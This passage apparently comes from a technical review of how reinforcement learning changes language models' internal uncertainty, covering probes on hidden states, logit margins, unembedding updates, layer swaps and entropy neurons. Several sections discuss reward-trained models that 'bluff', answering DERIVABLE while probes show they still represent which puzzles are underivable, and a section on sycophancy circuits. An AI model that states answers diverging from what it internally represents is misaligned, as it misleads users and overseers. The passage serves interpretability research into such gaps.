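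In one of these combinations, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a grade-school math problem, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. It was right on 70% of the training problems it answered, so answering would earn zero on average, the same as "I don't know", at a threshold of λ = 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With a penalty four times the threshold, the trained model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of held-out problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty a quarter above the threshold, it said "I don't know" to 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight before training, and to 1% of the rest. The reward can therefore strongly affect how much a model's "I don't know" reveals about its chance of being right. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't probe these models, so it isn't known whether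 the models kept an internal signal of which problems they could solve.

### The frozen probe after the collapse

For the logic puzzles, they fitted a logistic regression to the starting model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They used 70% of 800 puzzles for fitting and the rest for testing. The probe had the best test accuracy, 99%, at layer 27 of 36, so they used that layer. They then applied the frozen probe to each trained model's last checkpoint and fitted a new probe there. The table shows six of the runs.

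| Reward and payoff ratio | Honest on underivable puzzles | Frozen probe, original cutoff | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refit probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, 0.40 | 0% | 50.8% | 0.916 | 97.5% |
| Checker, 0.80 | 0% | 54.2% | 0.966 | 97.5% |
| Lottery, 0.95 | 1% | 72.5% | 0.987 | 97.9% |
| Checker, 0.93 | 35% | 87.1% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| Checker, 0.95 | 68% | 91.2% | 0.998 | 97.9% |
| Checker, 2.00 | 99% | 99.2% | 1.000 | 99.2% |

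Ten runs from this starting model collapsed, six of them under the lottery. In all ten, the frozen probe still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. In the runs that ended honest, its accuracy at the same cutoff was 91% to 99.6%.

A positive score means the probe classifies the puzzle as derivable. In the honest runs, the underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18. In the collapsed runs, they averaged between +2 and +13, while the derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27. If we read the probe's sigmoid output as a probability, even the lowest of these collapsed-run averages, +2, corresponds to an 88% chance that the puzzle is derivable.

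Hypothesis 2 predicts this pattern. The old direction still separates the two kinds of puzzle, but the underivable ones have moved along it, and most have crossed the cutoff. Looking only at AUROC would hide this shift at layer 27, while looking only at accuracy would make it seem that the harshest reward had erased the distinction.

The refit probes rule out wholesale loss. They were 97.5% to 98.8% accurate in the collapsed models, compared with 99% in the starting model, a difference of only a few puzzles on a test set of 240. In a second series, with proofs three levels deep, the original probe was about 90% accurate, and refit probes were 88% to 90% accurate in the six runs that collapsed.

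The shift lowered AUROC, which a pure offset would have left unchanged. Among the runs with the checker, AUROC was lowest where the payoff ratio was lowest. At layer 25, however, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.99 or higher in all ten collapsed models, so most of the damage to the ranking seems to occur between layers 25 and 27. Bottman and Oblomkov don't report how the scores at layer 25 compare with the cutoff there. The scores of the underivable puzzles may already have shifted at that layer, which would mean the change started earlier in the network.

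### Truth or the coming verdict

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model "stops reporting the truth but still represents it", so they call its answers bluffs. The refit probes support the claim that the network still computes which puzzles are derivable. One of the recovered runs fell to 6% honest at step 80 and was back at 81% by step 120, which would be surprising if the model had lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart. But Bottman and Oblomkov report probe results only for the end of that run, so its internal scores at the low point are unknown.

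The frozen probe gives weaker support for the view that the model internally disagrees with what it writes. If a score above the cutoff means that a model represents a puzzle as derivable, the collapsed models represent most underivable puzzles as derivable, which matches their answers. Only the ranking supports the view.

They read the probe at the last token of the prompt, and the fine-tuned model begins each answer with its verdict. Before reinforcement learning, that verdict was almost always right, so the probe could have learned the truth, the coming verdict or a mixture of the two. The same doubt applies to Du and colleagues' truth probes.

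Suppose the score is the sum of two components. A truth component adds 8 for derivable puzzles and subtracts 8 for underivable ones. A verdict component adds 10 when the model is about to write DERIVABLE and subtracts 10 when it is about to write UNDERIVABLE. Before training, the scores are +18 and −18. After the collapse, the verdict component is +10 for every puzzle, so the scores become +18 and +2. The probe now classifies every puzzle as derivable but still ranks them perfectly, much as in the experiment. The scores changed only because the model is now about to write DERIVABLE for every puzzle, while its representation of truth stayed the same.

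The probe could also get the same scores without any separate truth component, if it measures only how strongly the model leans toward DERIVABLE and the collapsed model leans that way less strongly on underivable puzzles. In the run that ended 35% honest, the model answered DERIVABLE to 65% of the underivable puzzles, but the probe classified only about 26% of them that way, assuming it made no errors on derivable ones. The probe evidently wasn't copying the final answer. But the same gap would appear if the last nine layers strengthened an existing lean toward DERIVABLE, so this run doesn't show which explanation is right.

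The AUROC of the logit margin between the two verdicts would show whether the output still contains the distinction, but the paper doesn't report it for the collapsed models.

Ravulapalli and Chadha made a related comparison in Pythia 1.4B, a base model, using questions about which task a prompt had assigned to which name. They fitted one classifier to the final hidden state and another to the logits of the 25 possible answers, then tested both on questions the model had got wrong. They detected no advantage for the hidden-state classifier, but the test was small.

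Researchers could also make the truth and the verdict disagree when they fit the probe, for example by instructing the starting model to give false answers on half of the puzzles. Another option is to read the state before the prompt asks for a verdict, or in earlier layers. The better ranking at layer 25 fits the earlier evidence that middle layers follow the correct answer more reliably than later ones, but a difference of two layers is too small to support this strongly.

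### What frozen and refit probes can each show

The collapsed models show why a single probe result is not enough. Under the harshest reward, the old direction still ranked the puzzles (an AUROC of 0.92) and a refit probe still separated them (97.5% accuracy), but the old cutoff did little better than chance (51%).

A frozen probe can fail even though the information is intact, because reinforcement learning has rotated the direction that encodes it or changed the scale of the hidden states. A refit probe is trained on the correct labels again, so it can succeed by using a direction unrelated to the original signal, such as one that reflects only the wording of the prompts.

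*Beyond Fixed Directions*, whose rotated directions were an earlier example of reorganization, uses refit probes. The study used 200 math problems and 200 factual questions to compare Qwen3 0.6B with a public checkpoint that a third party had trained with GRPO on grade-school math. At the best layer, a probe distinguished the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.00 before and after training, and accuracy went from 99.75% to 99.5%.

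The direction between the average math state and the average factual state changed much more. Across the 28 layers, the cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453, with a minimum of 0.17 in the middle of the network. For the weight vectors of the fitted probes, the average was 0.445. The hidden states for identical prompts also moved apart, more so in deeper layers, with an average cosine of 0.987 at the first layer and 0.489 at the last.

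These results show that decoding can be near-perfect even after a large rotation in the probe direction. The study doesn't report applying the original probe to the trained model, so it is unclear whether the old direction stopped working.

The AUROC of 1.00 after fine-tuning is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached 0.991, and both models received the same prompts. A network could change almost everything about how it represents math and facts, and a refit probe would still separate the two. Bottman and Oblomkov's paired puzzles are a much harder test in this respect.

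The paper notes that it has no comparison with directions unrelated to the task, so the rotation may be general drift. The checkpoint's training settings are also unknown, and the label has nothing to do with truth or confidence. The study therefore gives a reason to measure rotation after reinforcement learning, but no estimate of how far a truth direction usually turns.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a network

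That checkpoint moved far more than the ones Tsatsos set aside, whose hidden states kept average cosines of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models. Those checkpoints came from a project that trained base models on math using only reinforcement learning. Their direction between safe and unsafe prompts had a cosine of at least 0.999 with that of the base models, and the frozen harmfulness probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos warns that these checkpoints are not evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The prompts were also very different from the math problems used in training, on which the hidden states may have moved more.

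Even a cosine of 0.9998 leaves room for a change that matters. For two vectors of equal length L, the distance between them is

L √( 2(1 − cosine) ).

At a cosine of 0.9998, the distance between the two vectors is 2% of the vector's length, which agrees with the relative distances of 0.6% to 1.8% that Tsatsos measured. Suppose a hidden state has length 100, and true claims average +1.5 along the truth direction and false ones −1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A shift of 2 units toward "true" keeps the cosine at 0.9998, but the share of false claims on the correct side of zero falls from 93% to 31%. If every claim shifts equally, AUROC doesn't change, so Tsatsos's AUROC comparison couldn't have detected the shift either.

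A random change of that size would be harmless, because a random vector of length 2 in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.03 along any given direction. But reinforcement learning doesn't change the network at random, and a reward that favors one verdict tends to push the network along whichever directions control that verdict. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, 100 steps at a very small learning rate were enough to move most underivable puzzles across the probe's cutoff.

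The overall cosine can also hide change in the smaller coordinates of the hidden state. Tsatsos notes that a few coordinates have very large values, which dominate cosines between unscaled vectors. If these make up 95% of the squared length and stay fixed, a change equal to 2% of the whole vector's length is about 9% of the length of the remaining coordinates.

Comparisons of weights also suggest that the changes are small. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after ten training runs and counted the weights that hadn't changed. The paper classes preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning.

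| Training | Trained model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek Math 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% |

They report that RL changed 5% to 30% of weights, while the SFT stages they examined changed 85% to 94%. Their experiments suggest that the training data is a main cause of this difference. A model needs fewer changes when it learns from text close to what it already writes, and SFT often trains it on text from elsewhere.

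The number of weights counted as unchanged depends partly on how these models store numbers. Their 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weight near 0.01 has to change by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. Mukherjee and colleagues also ignored differences of up to 0.00001. Many small adjustments could therefore have gone uncounted.

In a further experiment, the researchers repeated two of the runs, one with DPO and one with an online reinforcement learning method, and updated only the weights that had changed the first time. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run, and the new models did at least as well on the tests. This suggests that any changes to the other weights wouldn't matter much.

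Although the updates were sparse, the changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices in every layer. The updates were also close to full rank, so they could alter a hidden state in almost any direction. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, the changed 14% amounts to more than 90 billion weights. Normalization layers had few or no updates, so their learned gains are an unlikely source of changed confidence in these models. The entropy neurons described earlier could still act through the normalization even if the normalization itself did not change.

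The average change across all weights or all dimensions does not put a useful limit on how much reinforcement learning changes a model's uncertainty. A probe fitted to uncertainty can detect a shift that barely changes either average.

### Changed weights and changed text

Bottman and Oblomkov read their models' internal states at the end of a fixed prompt. Both models received identical text, so any difference between their states must have come from the weights. Many correctness probes instead use the model's state after it has written out its reasoning, and reinforcement learning changes that reasoning too.

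Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in the Stanford student report *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, describe a small experiment with Qwen2.5 0.5B. After SFT, they trained the model for 100 steps to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, rewarding correct equations. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the others sampled for the same problem. A correctness probe read at the end of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.904 before this training and 0.980 after it. Probes fitted at one checkpoint also worked at the other, with AUROCs of at least 0.95. Rewarding correct answers can evidently make the correctness signal easier to read while leaving the earlier probe direction usable.

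At words that expressed confidence, such as "Perfect" or "this works", the probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.887 to 0.852. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had no more effect on accuracy than adding a random vector, so there is no evidence that the model uses that direction to choose its answers.

Many solutions contained more than one answer. In 490 of them, the model first gave a correct equation and ended with a wrong one. A probe read at the start of each answer scored the correct ones 0.86 on average and the wrong ones 0.15. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this as evidence against a hidden memory of the right answer. The low score can also support nearly the opposite reading, because the model's state indicated that its last answer was probably wrong and the model gave it anyway.

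The rise from 0.904 to 0.980 has two possible causes. The trained network may represent correctness more clearly, or it may write solutions in which correctness is easier to recognize. Running both networks on the same text separates them. If s is the probe's score, or any other measurement of the hidden states, the total change splits into

[ s(new model, new text) − s(old model, new text) ] + [ s(old model, new text) − s(old model, old text) ].

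The first bracket is the effect of the changed weights, and the second is the effect of the changed text. In one small GRPO experiment that penalized flattery of the user, a measure of sycophancy in the hidden states unexpectedly rose by 0.29 after training. The measure was 0.32 higher when the original model read the trained model's responses than when it read its own. The changed weights therefore contributed about −0.03, and essentially the whole increase came from the changed text.

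Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report this control. They could have the SFT model read the reinforcement-trained model's solutions and fit a correctness probe to the SFT model's hidden states. An AUROC near 0.98 would mean that the change in the text accounts for most of the improvement, and one near 0.90 would suggest that the change in the weights does.

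## Where in the network the output shift arises

Running two models on the same text isolates the effect of their different weights, but training changes weights throughout the network. The literal version of hypothesis 1 puts the whole effect in the last matrix, the unembedding. For a YES/NO question, the base model's logit margin is u · h, where u is the readout direction and h the normalized final hidden state. If training changes these by Δu and Δh, the margin changes by

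Δm = Δu · h + u · Δh + Δu · Δh

The first term is the output shift from changing only the unembedding, and the second is the shift from changing only the hidden states. The third can be nonzero only if both have changed.

If fine-tuning literally changed only the readout, Δh would be zero. That is hard to reconcile with the models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained with GRPO, where the probe's scores at layer 27 of 36 changed. But the readout term, Δu · h, could still account for most of the change in the output.

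The output alone can't show whether a shift comes from the final hidden state or the unembedding. *HeadEdit* (2026) changes a model's behavior by shrinking its final hidden state along a few chosen directions, and notes that a small edit to the unembedding would produce exactly the same logits. This is because W(Ah) = (WA)h, where W is the unembedding, A is the edit and h is the hidden state. Locating the change therefore requires examining the weights and hidden states, or swapping them between models.

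### What one reinforcement learning step does

Tomihari analyzes a single step of reinforcement learning and separates the effect of updating the unembedding from the effect of updating everything else. Suppose the model samples token y in a context whose final hidden state is h₁, and receives reward r. The step changes the unembedding W by

ΔW = η r (e_y − π₁) h₁ᵀ

where η is the learning rate, π₁ is the model's list of token probabilities in that context, and e_y is a list with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. In a different context, with final state h₂, the logits then change by

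ΔW h₂ = η r (h₁ · h₂) (e_y − π₁).

The dot product h₁ · h₂ measures how similar the two states are. The list e_y − π₁ is positive for the sampled token and negative for every other token. If the reward and the dot product are both positive, the sampled token also gains more than any other token in the second context, whatever that context is about.

Tomihari calls this the Representation component because its size depends on how similar the hidden states are, although it comes from updating the unembedding. The Gradient component comes from updating all the other weights. It depends on how similarly the two hidden states respond to a change in those weights, so it can affect different contexts in different ways.

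The dot products seem to be positive in practice. Across 500 prompts, the lowest cosine similarity between two final states was 0.25 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 3B.

Suppose the model is rewarded for answering YES to one question. If the final state for a second question has the same length as the first and a cosine of 0.6 with it, the second question's margin for YES over NO rises 60% as much, even if its correct answer is NO. When the cosine is nearly the same for all pairs of questions, the update shifts every margin by about the same amount. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.085 in Pythia and 0.32 in Qwen, so the same step would shift some of Qwen's margins far more than others.

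According to Tomihari, this explains why reinforcement learning makes models more confident. The model mostly samples tokens it already considers likely, and rewarding them makes them likelier still. The explanation also depends on which tokens earn the reward, however. Averaged over all the tokens the model might sample in a context, the push on token v's logit is proportional to

π(v) · ( r(v) − average reward ).

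If every token receives the same reward, the training updates cancel out. The model's confidence rises when the likely tokens receive more reward than average, and falls when they receive less.

In Tomihari's experiment, the entropy of the first output token fell steadily as a Pythia 2.8B model, already trained with SFT, was trained with GRPO on a reward model's scores. After one epoch with the data split by reward, entropy averaged 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. These results are consistent with the unembedding causing the fall, but they don't show that it did, because training updated the whole network.

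### How much the unembedding changes

One of Tomihari's plots seems to single out the unembedding. It shows, for each group of weights θ, how much of its eventual change is complete at training step t:

‖θ_t − θ_start‖ / ‖θ_end − θ_start‖

The unembedding approaches 1 faster than any transformer layer, so it finishes moving early. It may still change very little, because every group ends at 1 by definition, however far it moves. For example, if the unembedding moves a total distance of 0.001 and completes 80% of that in the first epoch, while a middle layer moves 0.1 and completes 50%, the unembedding is ahead on the plot even though the middle layer has moved more than 60 times as far.

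The average length of the unembedding's rows was 0.9892 both before and after GRPO, so training didn't raise confidence by making the rows longer. The rows could still have changed direction, because a row that moves by 0.01 at right angles to itself gets longer by only 0.00005.

Weights outside the unembedding can also change mostly early in training. *PRISM* (2026) tracked the absolute size of weight changes in reinforcement learning runs of up to 960 steps. Most of the change came in the first 200 to 400 steps, and attention layers changed more than feed-forward layers.

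Tomihari also came close to testing the literal hypothesis directly, by using reinforcement learning to train only the unembedding for one epoch. The reward barely improved, then rose sharply once training included the whole network, so changing the unembedding alone did little of what full training does. But the reward scored whole responses, and improving those requires favoring different tokens in different contexts, which is a much more complex change than adding an offset to a YES/NO margin. Tomihari doesn't report calibration after the unembedding-only stage.

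### Entropy neurons

Confidence can also change just before the unembedding, where the entropy neurons identified by Stolfo and colleagues shrink all the logits through the final normalization.

For example, suppose the hidden state has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The length becomes 12.5, so normalization shrinks the original part, and every logit that depends on it, to 80% of its former size. A margin of 2 falls to 1.6, which lowers the probability of YES from 88% to 83%. The tokens stay in the same order, much as they do at a higher temperature.

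To find these neurons in base and post-trained models, Du and colleagues used a score called LogitVar. For a neuron that writes the vector w,

LogitVar(w) = Var( W_v · w / ( ‖W_v‖ ‖w‖ ) )

where W_v is the unembedding row for token v and the variance is over all tokens in the vocabulary. The fraction is the cosine between the neuron's output and a token's row. When its variance is low, the neuron favors no token much more than any other. Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then kept the ten with the lowest LogitVar.

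Du and colleagues compared five pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. In each pair, eight to ten of the ten entropy neurons were the same. A ratio that combines a neuron's weight size with its LogitVar also barely changed for the shared neurons, differing on average by about 2% of the typical value in the Llama 2 pair and less than 1% in the others. They conclude that entropy neurons don't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from their base models.

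Both measures use only a neuron's output weights, but its effect also depends on how strongly it activates, so the evidence cannot rule out a change in that effect. If post-training halved the activation in the example above, the neuron would add a vector of length 3.75 instead of 7.5. All the logits would become 17% larger, and neither measure would change. Researchers could test whether activation changes contribute to the confidence gap by fixing the neurons' activations at the same values in both models and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

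Even so, entropy neurons could explain only part of the problem. They rescale margins, so they can't create an offset, and they don't fully determine how sharp a model's predictions are. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removing the three strongest entropy neurons from GPT-2 Small gave it the same average entropy as a version without normalization. The two models' losses still differed by about 2%, so the overconfidence of the version without normalization must have other causes as well.

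### A verdict behind a misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues studied Qwen3-0.6B, the small post-trained model mentioned earlier that answered YES to every logic question. They built the questions from 30 proof patterns, each written in 20 subject areas. Each question listed premises and a candidate conclusion. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises, and the others differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, usually a negation.

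The model's logit margin was positive on every question, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The margin still had an AUROC of 0.887. A probe on layer 18, tested on proof patterns it hadn't seen, reached 0.964.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new cutoff for the margin on 29 of the 30 patterns and tested it on the remaining one. Repeating this for each pattern raised overall accuracy to 81.0%. The cutoff was about 2.93, which means that any conclusion with less than a 95% probability of YES was counted as a NO. No other cutoff would have done much better, because the average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. The best possible cutoff between two normal distributions that far apart is right about 81% of the time.

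They use the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated readout | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed verdict | About 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Absent verdict | Low | Low | Neither |

The 0.6B model's readout is mainly miscalibrated, but a small part of the model's uncertainty information does not show up in the output at all, which is why the probe outperforms the margin. In larger post-trained models from the same family, the probe's advantage almost disappears.

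| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's low score on free answers has a different cause. In 113 of its 1,200 responses, it wrote neither YES nor NO.

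To check that their method didn't find a hidden verdict everywhere, Villuri and colleagues asked the 0.6B model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. The wrong answers were the correct end points of other paths, so the coordinates alone didn't show which answers were wrong. For paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, close to the pattern for an absent verdict, where "absent" means only that a linear probe couldn't find it. For two or three steps, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, so the hidden states contained a weak signal that was mostly not reflected in the margin.

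The probe's score of 0.964 on the logic questions partly reflects how plausible a conclusion sounds, since a probe still reached 0.82 with the premises removed. For invalid conclusions that swapped two roles but kept the same words, the score fell from 0.92 with the premises to 0.59 without them. This larger drop is better evidence that the model used the premises.

One failure doesn't fit any of the three diagnoses. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, its margin had an AUROC as low as 0.03, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Reversing the margin's sign would correct the ranking, but moving the threshold would not.

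### Where the offset comes from

The offset can come from much earlier in the network than the threshold, which is the last step before the answer. Villuri and colleagues showed this by adding four worked examples to the 0.6B model's prompt. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The ranking of the questions stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.79. The unembedding was the same in both conditions, so the whole shift came from the hidden states.

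The offset also varied with the prompt's wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy fell as the size of the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A threshold fitted to one phrasing only partly worked on another. Post-training could likewise shift a model's answers by changing how its earlier layers process the question.

Villuri and colleagues also tested two base models, and the results go against the usual explanation that post-training creates the offset. The base 0.6B model already answered YES almost every time. Its average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and its AUROC was 0.91. The base 4B model's average margin was only 0.2 standard deviations below zero, and it answered correctly 91.4% of the time. The post-trained 4B model was also well centered, with 46.5% of its margins positive.

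Post-training therefore didn't create the small model's offset or introduce one in the larger model. It might have increased the small model's offset from 2.6 to 4.6, but the two figures come from different prompt formats. When the post-trained 0.6B model received the base model's prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.60, so a direct comparison in that format isn't very informative. Villuri and colleagues describe the offset as a property of small models that disappears with scale, but this claim is based on two model sizes from one family.

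These results are consistent with Bottman and Oblomkov's, in which a reward for unproved claims moved a well-behaved model toward one answer. Offsets can come from pretraining, the prompt or a reward. An offset in a post-trained model is evidence that post-training caused it only if researchers have also measured the base model.

### Swapping late layers between models

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested the functional version of hypothesis 1 more directly by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another. It used five pairs of base and instruct models, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and split each network at about 60% of its depth.

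For each prompt, both models wrote their most probable tokens until they first disagreed. At that point, Zhou measured the margin between the instruct model's token and the base model's token in all four combinations of early and late layers. Replacing the base model's late layers with the instruct model's moved the margin toward the instruct model's token by

- 0.76 logits when the early layers came from the base model
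- 2.44 logits when the early layers came from the instruct model.

The late layers had less than a third of their usual effect when they followed the base model's early layers. If post-training had changed only the late layers, the two effects would have been equal, because both models' early layers would have produced the same hidden states. The difference between the effects, which Zhou calls the interaction, was positive in all five families and at every dividing point tested. It was still 0.34 when Zhou swapped only the final block.

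Zhou used the instruct model's normalization and unembedding for all four combinations, then repeated the analysis with the base model's. The interaction was almost the same, 1.68 and 1.70. The unembedding could still contribute to the shift, because the interaction doesn't measure the kind of uniform offset that the literal hypothesis predicts. If the new unembedding added 2 to the margin in every combination, the 2 would cancel when Zhou subtracted one margin from another.

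Models trained from the same base can also differ greatly. Zhou compared several models trained from Llama 3.1 8B, including the successive stages of Tulu 3.

| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | Interaction, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2, SFT on math | −0.54 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 0.46 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tulu 3 after RLVR | 2.20 |
| Meta's instruct model | 1.57 |

OpenMath2 comes closest to the functional version of hypothesis 1. On math prompts, its late layers shifted the margin by 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed its own. Most of its new behavior on those prompts apparently does not require changes to the base model's hidden states.

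The rise from 1.73 to 2.20 is the only figure here for a separate reinforcement learning stage. It suggests that RLVR made the late layers depend more on earlier changes, but Zhou cautions against attributing the increase to RLVR. Each Tulu model disagrees with the base model at different points, so the comparison doesn't use the same tokens.

In a controlled experiment, Zhou trained pairs of models to produce identical responses. One model in each pair received ordinary instructions, such as a request for a particular output format, and the other made-up codes with the same meaning. Learning the codes raised the interaction by 5.6 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two models can therefore learn the same outputs while dividing the computation differently between early and late layers.

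Other interventions suggest that late layers matter but do not show that they act alone. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), freezing the late layers of vision-language models during reinforcement learning removed the gains. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT changed the early layers of OLMo 2 models least, and that the changes grew after the midpoint. Swapping blocks of early or late layers between the base and SFT models hurt performance, while swapping middle layers did little harm.

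None of these swap experiments measured truth judgments or calibration. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) compared old and new unembeddings in models fine-tuned on new facts and found a similar pattern of accuracy with both, but it tested recall and did not use reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues passed a post-trained model's states through the base unembedding and recovered good calibration, but only after training a linear map to make those states resemble the base model's.

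One could test the literal hypothesis directly by giving a base model and its reinforcement-trained successor the same YES/NO questions, then passing each model's final states through both models' unembeddings. The four resulting margins would give every term in the formula at the start of this section. This requires no further training, but nobody seems to have published such a test that measures calibration.

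### Predictions at each layer

Another way to locate the shift is to ask what each model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The logit lens applies the final normalization and unembedding to the hidden state at layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax( W · norm(h_ℓ) )

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output. At earlier layers, it assumes that the network already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the end. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that later layers can still rotate and mix the information, and that the readings are unreliable in early layers. A tuned lens reduces this problem by fitting a separate linear map and constant for each layer.

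Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to six pairs of base and instruct models. For each layer, Zhou calculated the KL divergence between that layer's prediction and the same model's final one. The instruct models stayed further from their final prediction until later in the network, even when Zhou compared only tokens on which the two models ended with similar confidence. For these tokens, the difference in the late layers was 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 nats with the tuned lens.

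Zhou also found that giving a base model the instruct model's late feed-forward layers increased the divergence near the end of the network by 0.34 nats, while swapping in the early or middle layers slightly reduced it. Random changes of a similar size had almost no effect. But in a second set of runs, the increase was only 0.07 nats, and the margin of error included zero. The size of the gap also depends on the text. The chat template accounted for about half of it, and on text written by the base models, the gap at matched confidence was close to zero.

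These results provide little evidence about overconfidence, because matching the models on final confidence removes the difference that a study of calibration needs to explain. They suggest that an instruct model's late layers do more to determine which token comes next, not that those layers inflate the token's probability.

Studies that isolate reinforcement learning disagree about the depth at which it acts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked features in Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct during GRPO on math problems. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Adding the features that training had strengthened to layer 27 of the original model raised its score under strict grading from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after training. Most of this gain came from putting answers in the required format, and accuracy with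 formatting ignored changed much less.

Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the hidden state at layer 27 carries the effects of changes in all the layers before it. Many small changes spread evenly through the network could therefore produce the increase with depth, so the increase doesn't show that training changed the late weights most. An even spread would fit Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning updates a similarly small share of the weights in nearly every weight matrix.

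*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5 1.5B with GRPO on a multi-turn game reorganized the middle of the network most, around layer 12, while early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. The location can depend on the model. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), GRPO activated a few concentrated attention heads in a Qwen math model but many heads across the early and middle layers of Llama 3.2.

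Fine-tuning could change the answer through the hidden state by altering attention heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares heads in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Post-training barely changed how the model retrieves the answer but strengthened the heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. Such a change would shift the margin through u · Δh even if the unembedding stayed the same.

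### The first tokens of a response

In longer answers, the output can also shift more at some positions in the text than at others. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, compared two base models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, with versions trained directly from them by reinforcement learning. They gave both models in each pair the same responses, written by the trained model, and compared the models' next-token probabilities at every position. The probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that.

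Training made certain two-token openings much more likely, such as Qwen's "Alright,". When Wang and colleagues supplied an effective opening to the Olmo base model, its accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the trained version. Much of the apparent change in the whole response therefore came from a change in its opening.

Confidence in the final answer might shift for the same reason, because the trained model has different reasoning in its context when it answers. To test this, researchers could give both models identical reasoning and compare the probabilities they assign to the answer that follows. The small differences that Wang and colleagues found at later positions don't show whether confidence still shifts when the reasoning is the same. If training raised the probability of a final answer from 60% to 90%, the KL divergence at that one token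 would be about 0.3 nats, which adds only 0.0003 to the average over a response of 1,000 tokens.

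## What a surviving direction says about the model's credence

If a probe still ranks claims well after post-training has changed a model's answers, that alone does not show that the model has kept its earlier beliefs and only stopped stating them. A credence is a degree of belief. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow, for example, will accept some bets on rain and turn down others. A probe score, by contrast, is a number that a researcher computes from a hidden state, using weights the researcher fitted.

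Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting well-calibrated probabilities from it. Calibrated probabilities are enough for flagging doubtful answers, but finding out whether training changed the model's own uncertainty requires measuring its credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Even a probe that predicts truth might be detecting something other than credence. If hidden states encoded how desirable a claim is, and desirable claims tended to be true, a probe could predict truth by detecting desirability.

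### Four standards for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that an internal representation is more belief-like the better it meets four standards.

- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the representation mostly marks true claims as true.
- Coherence: rewording a claim doesn't change its value, a claim and its negation get opposite values, and degrees of belief roughly obey the laws of probability.
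- Uniformity: one method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
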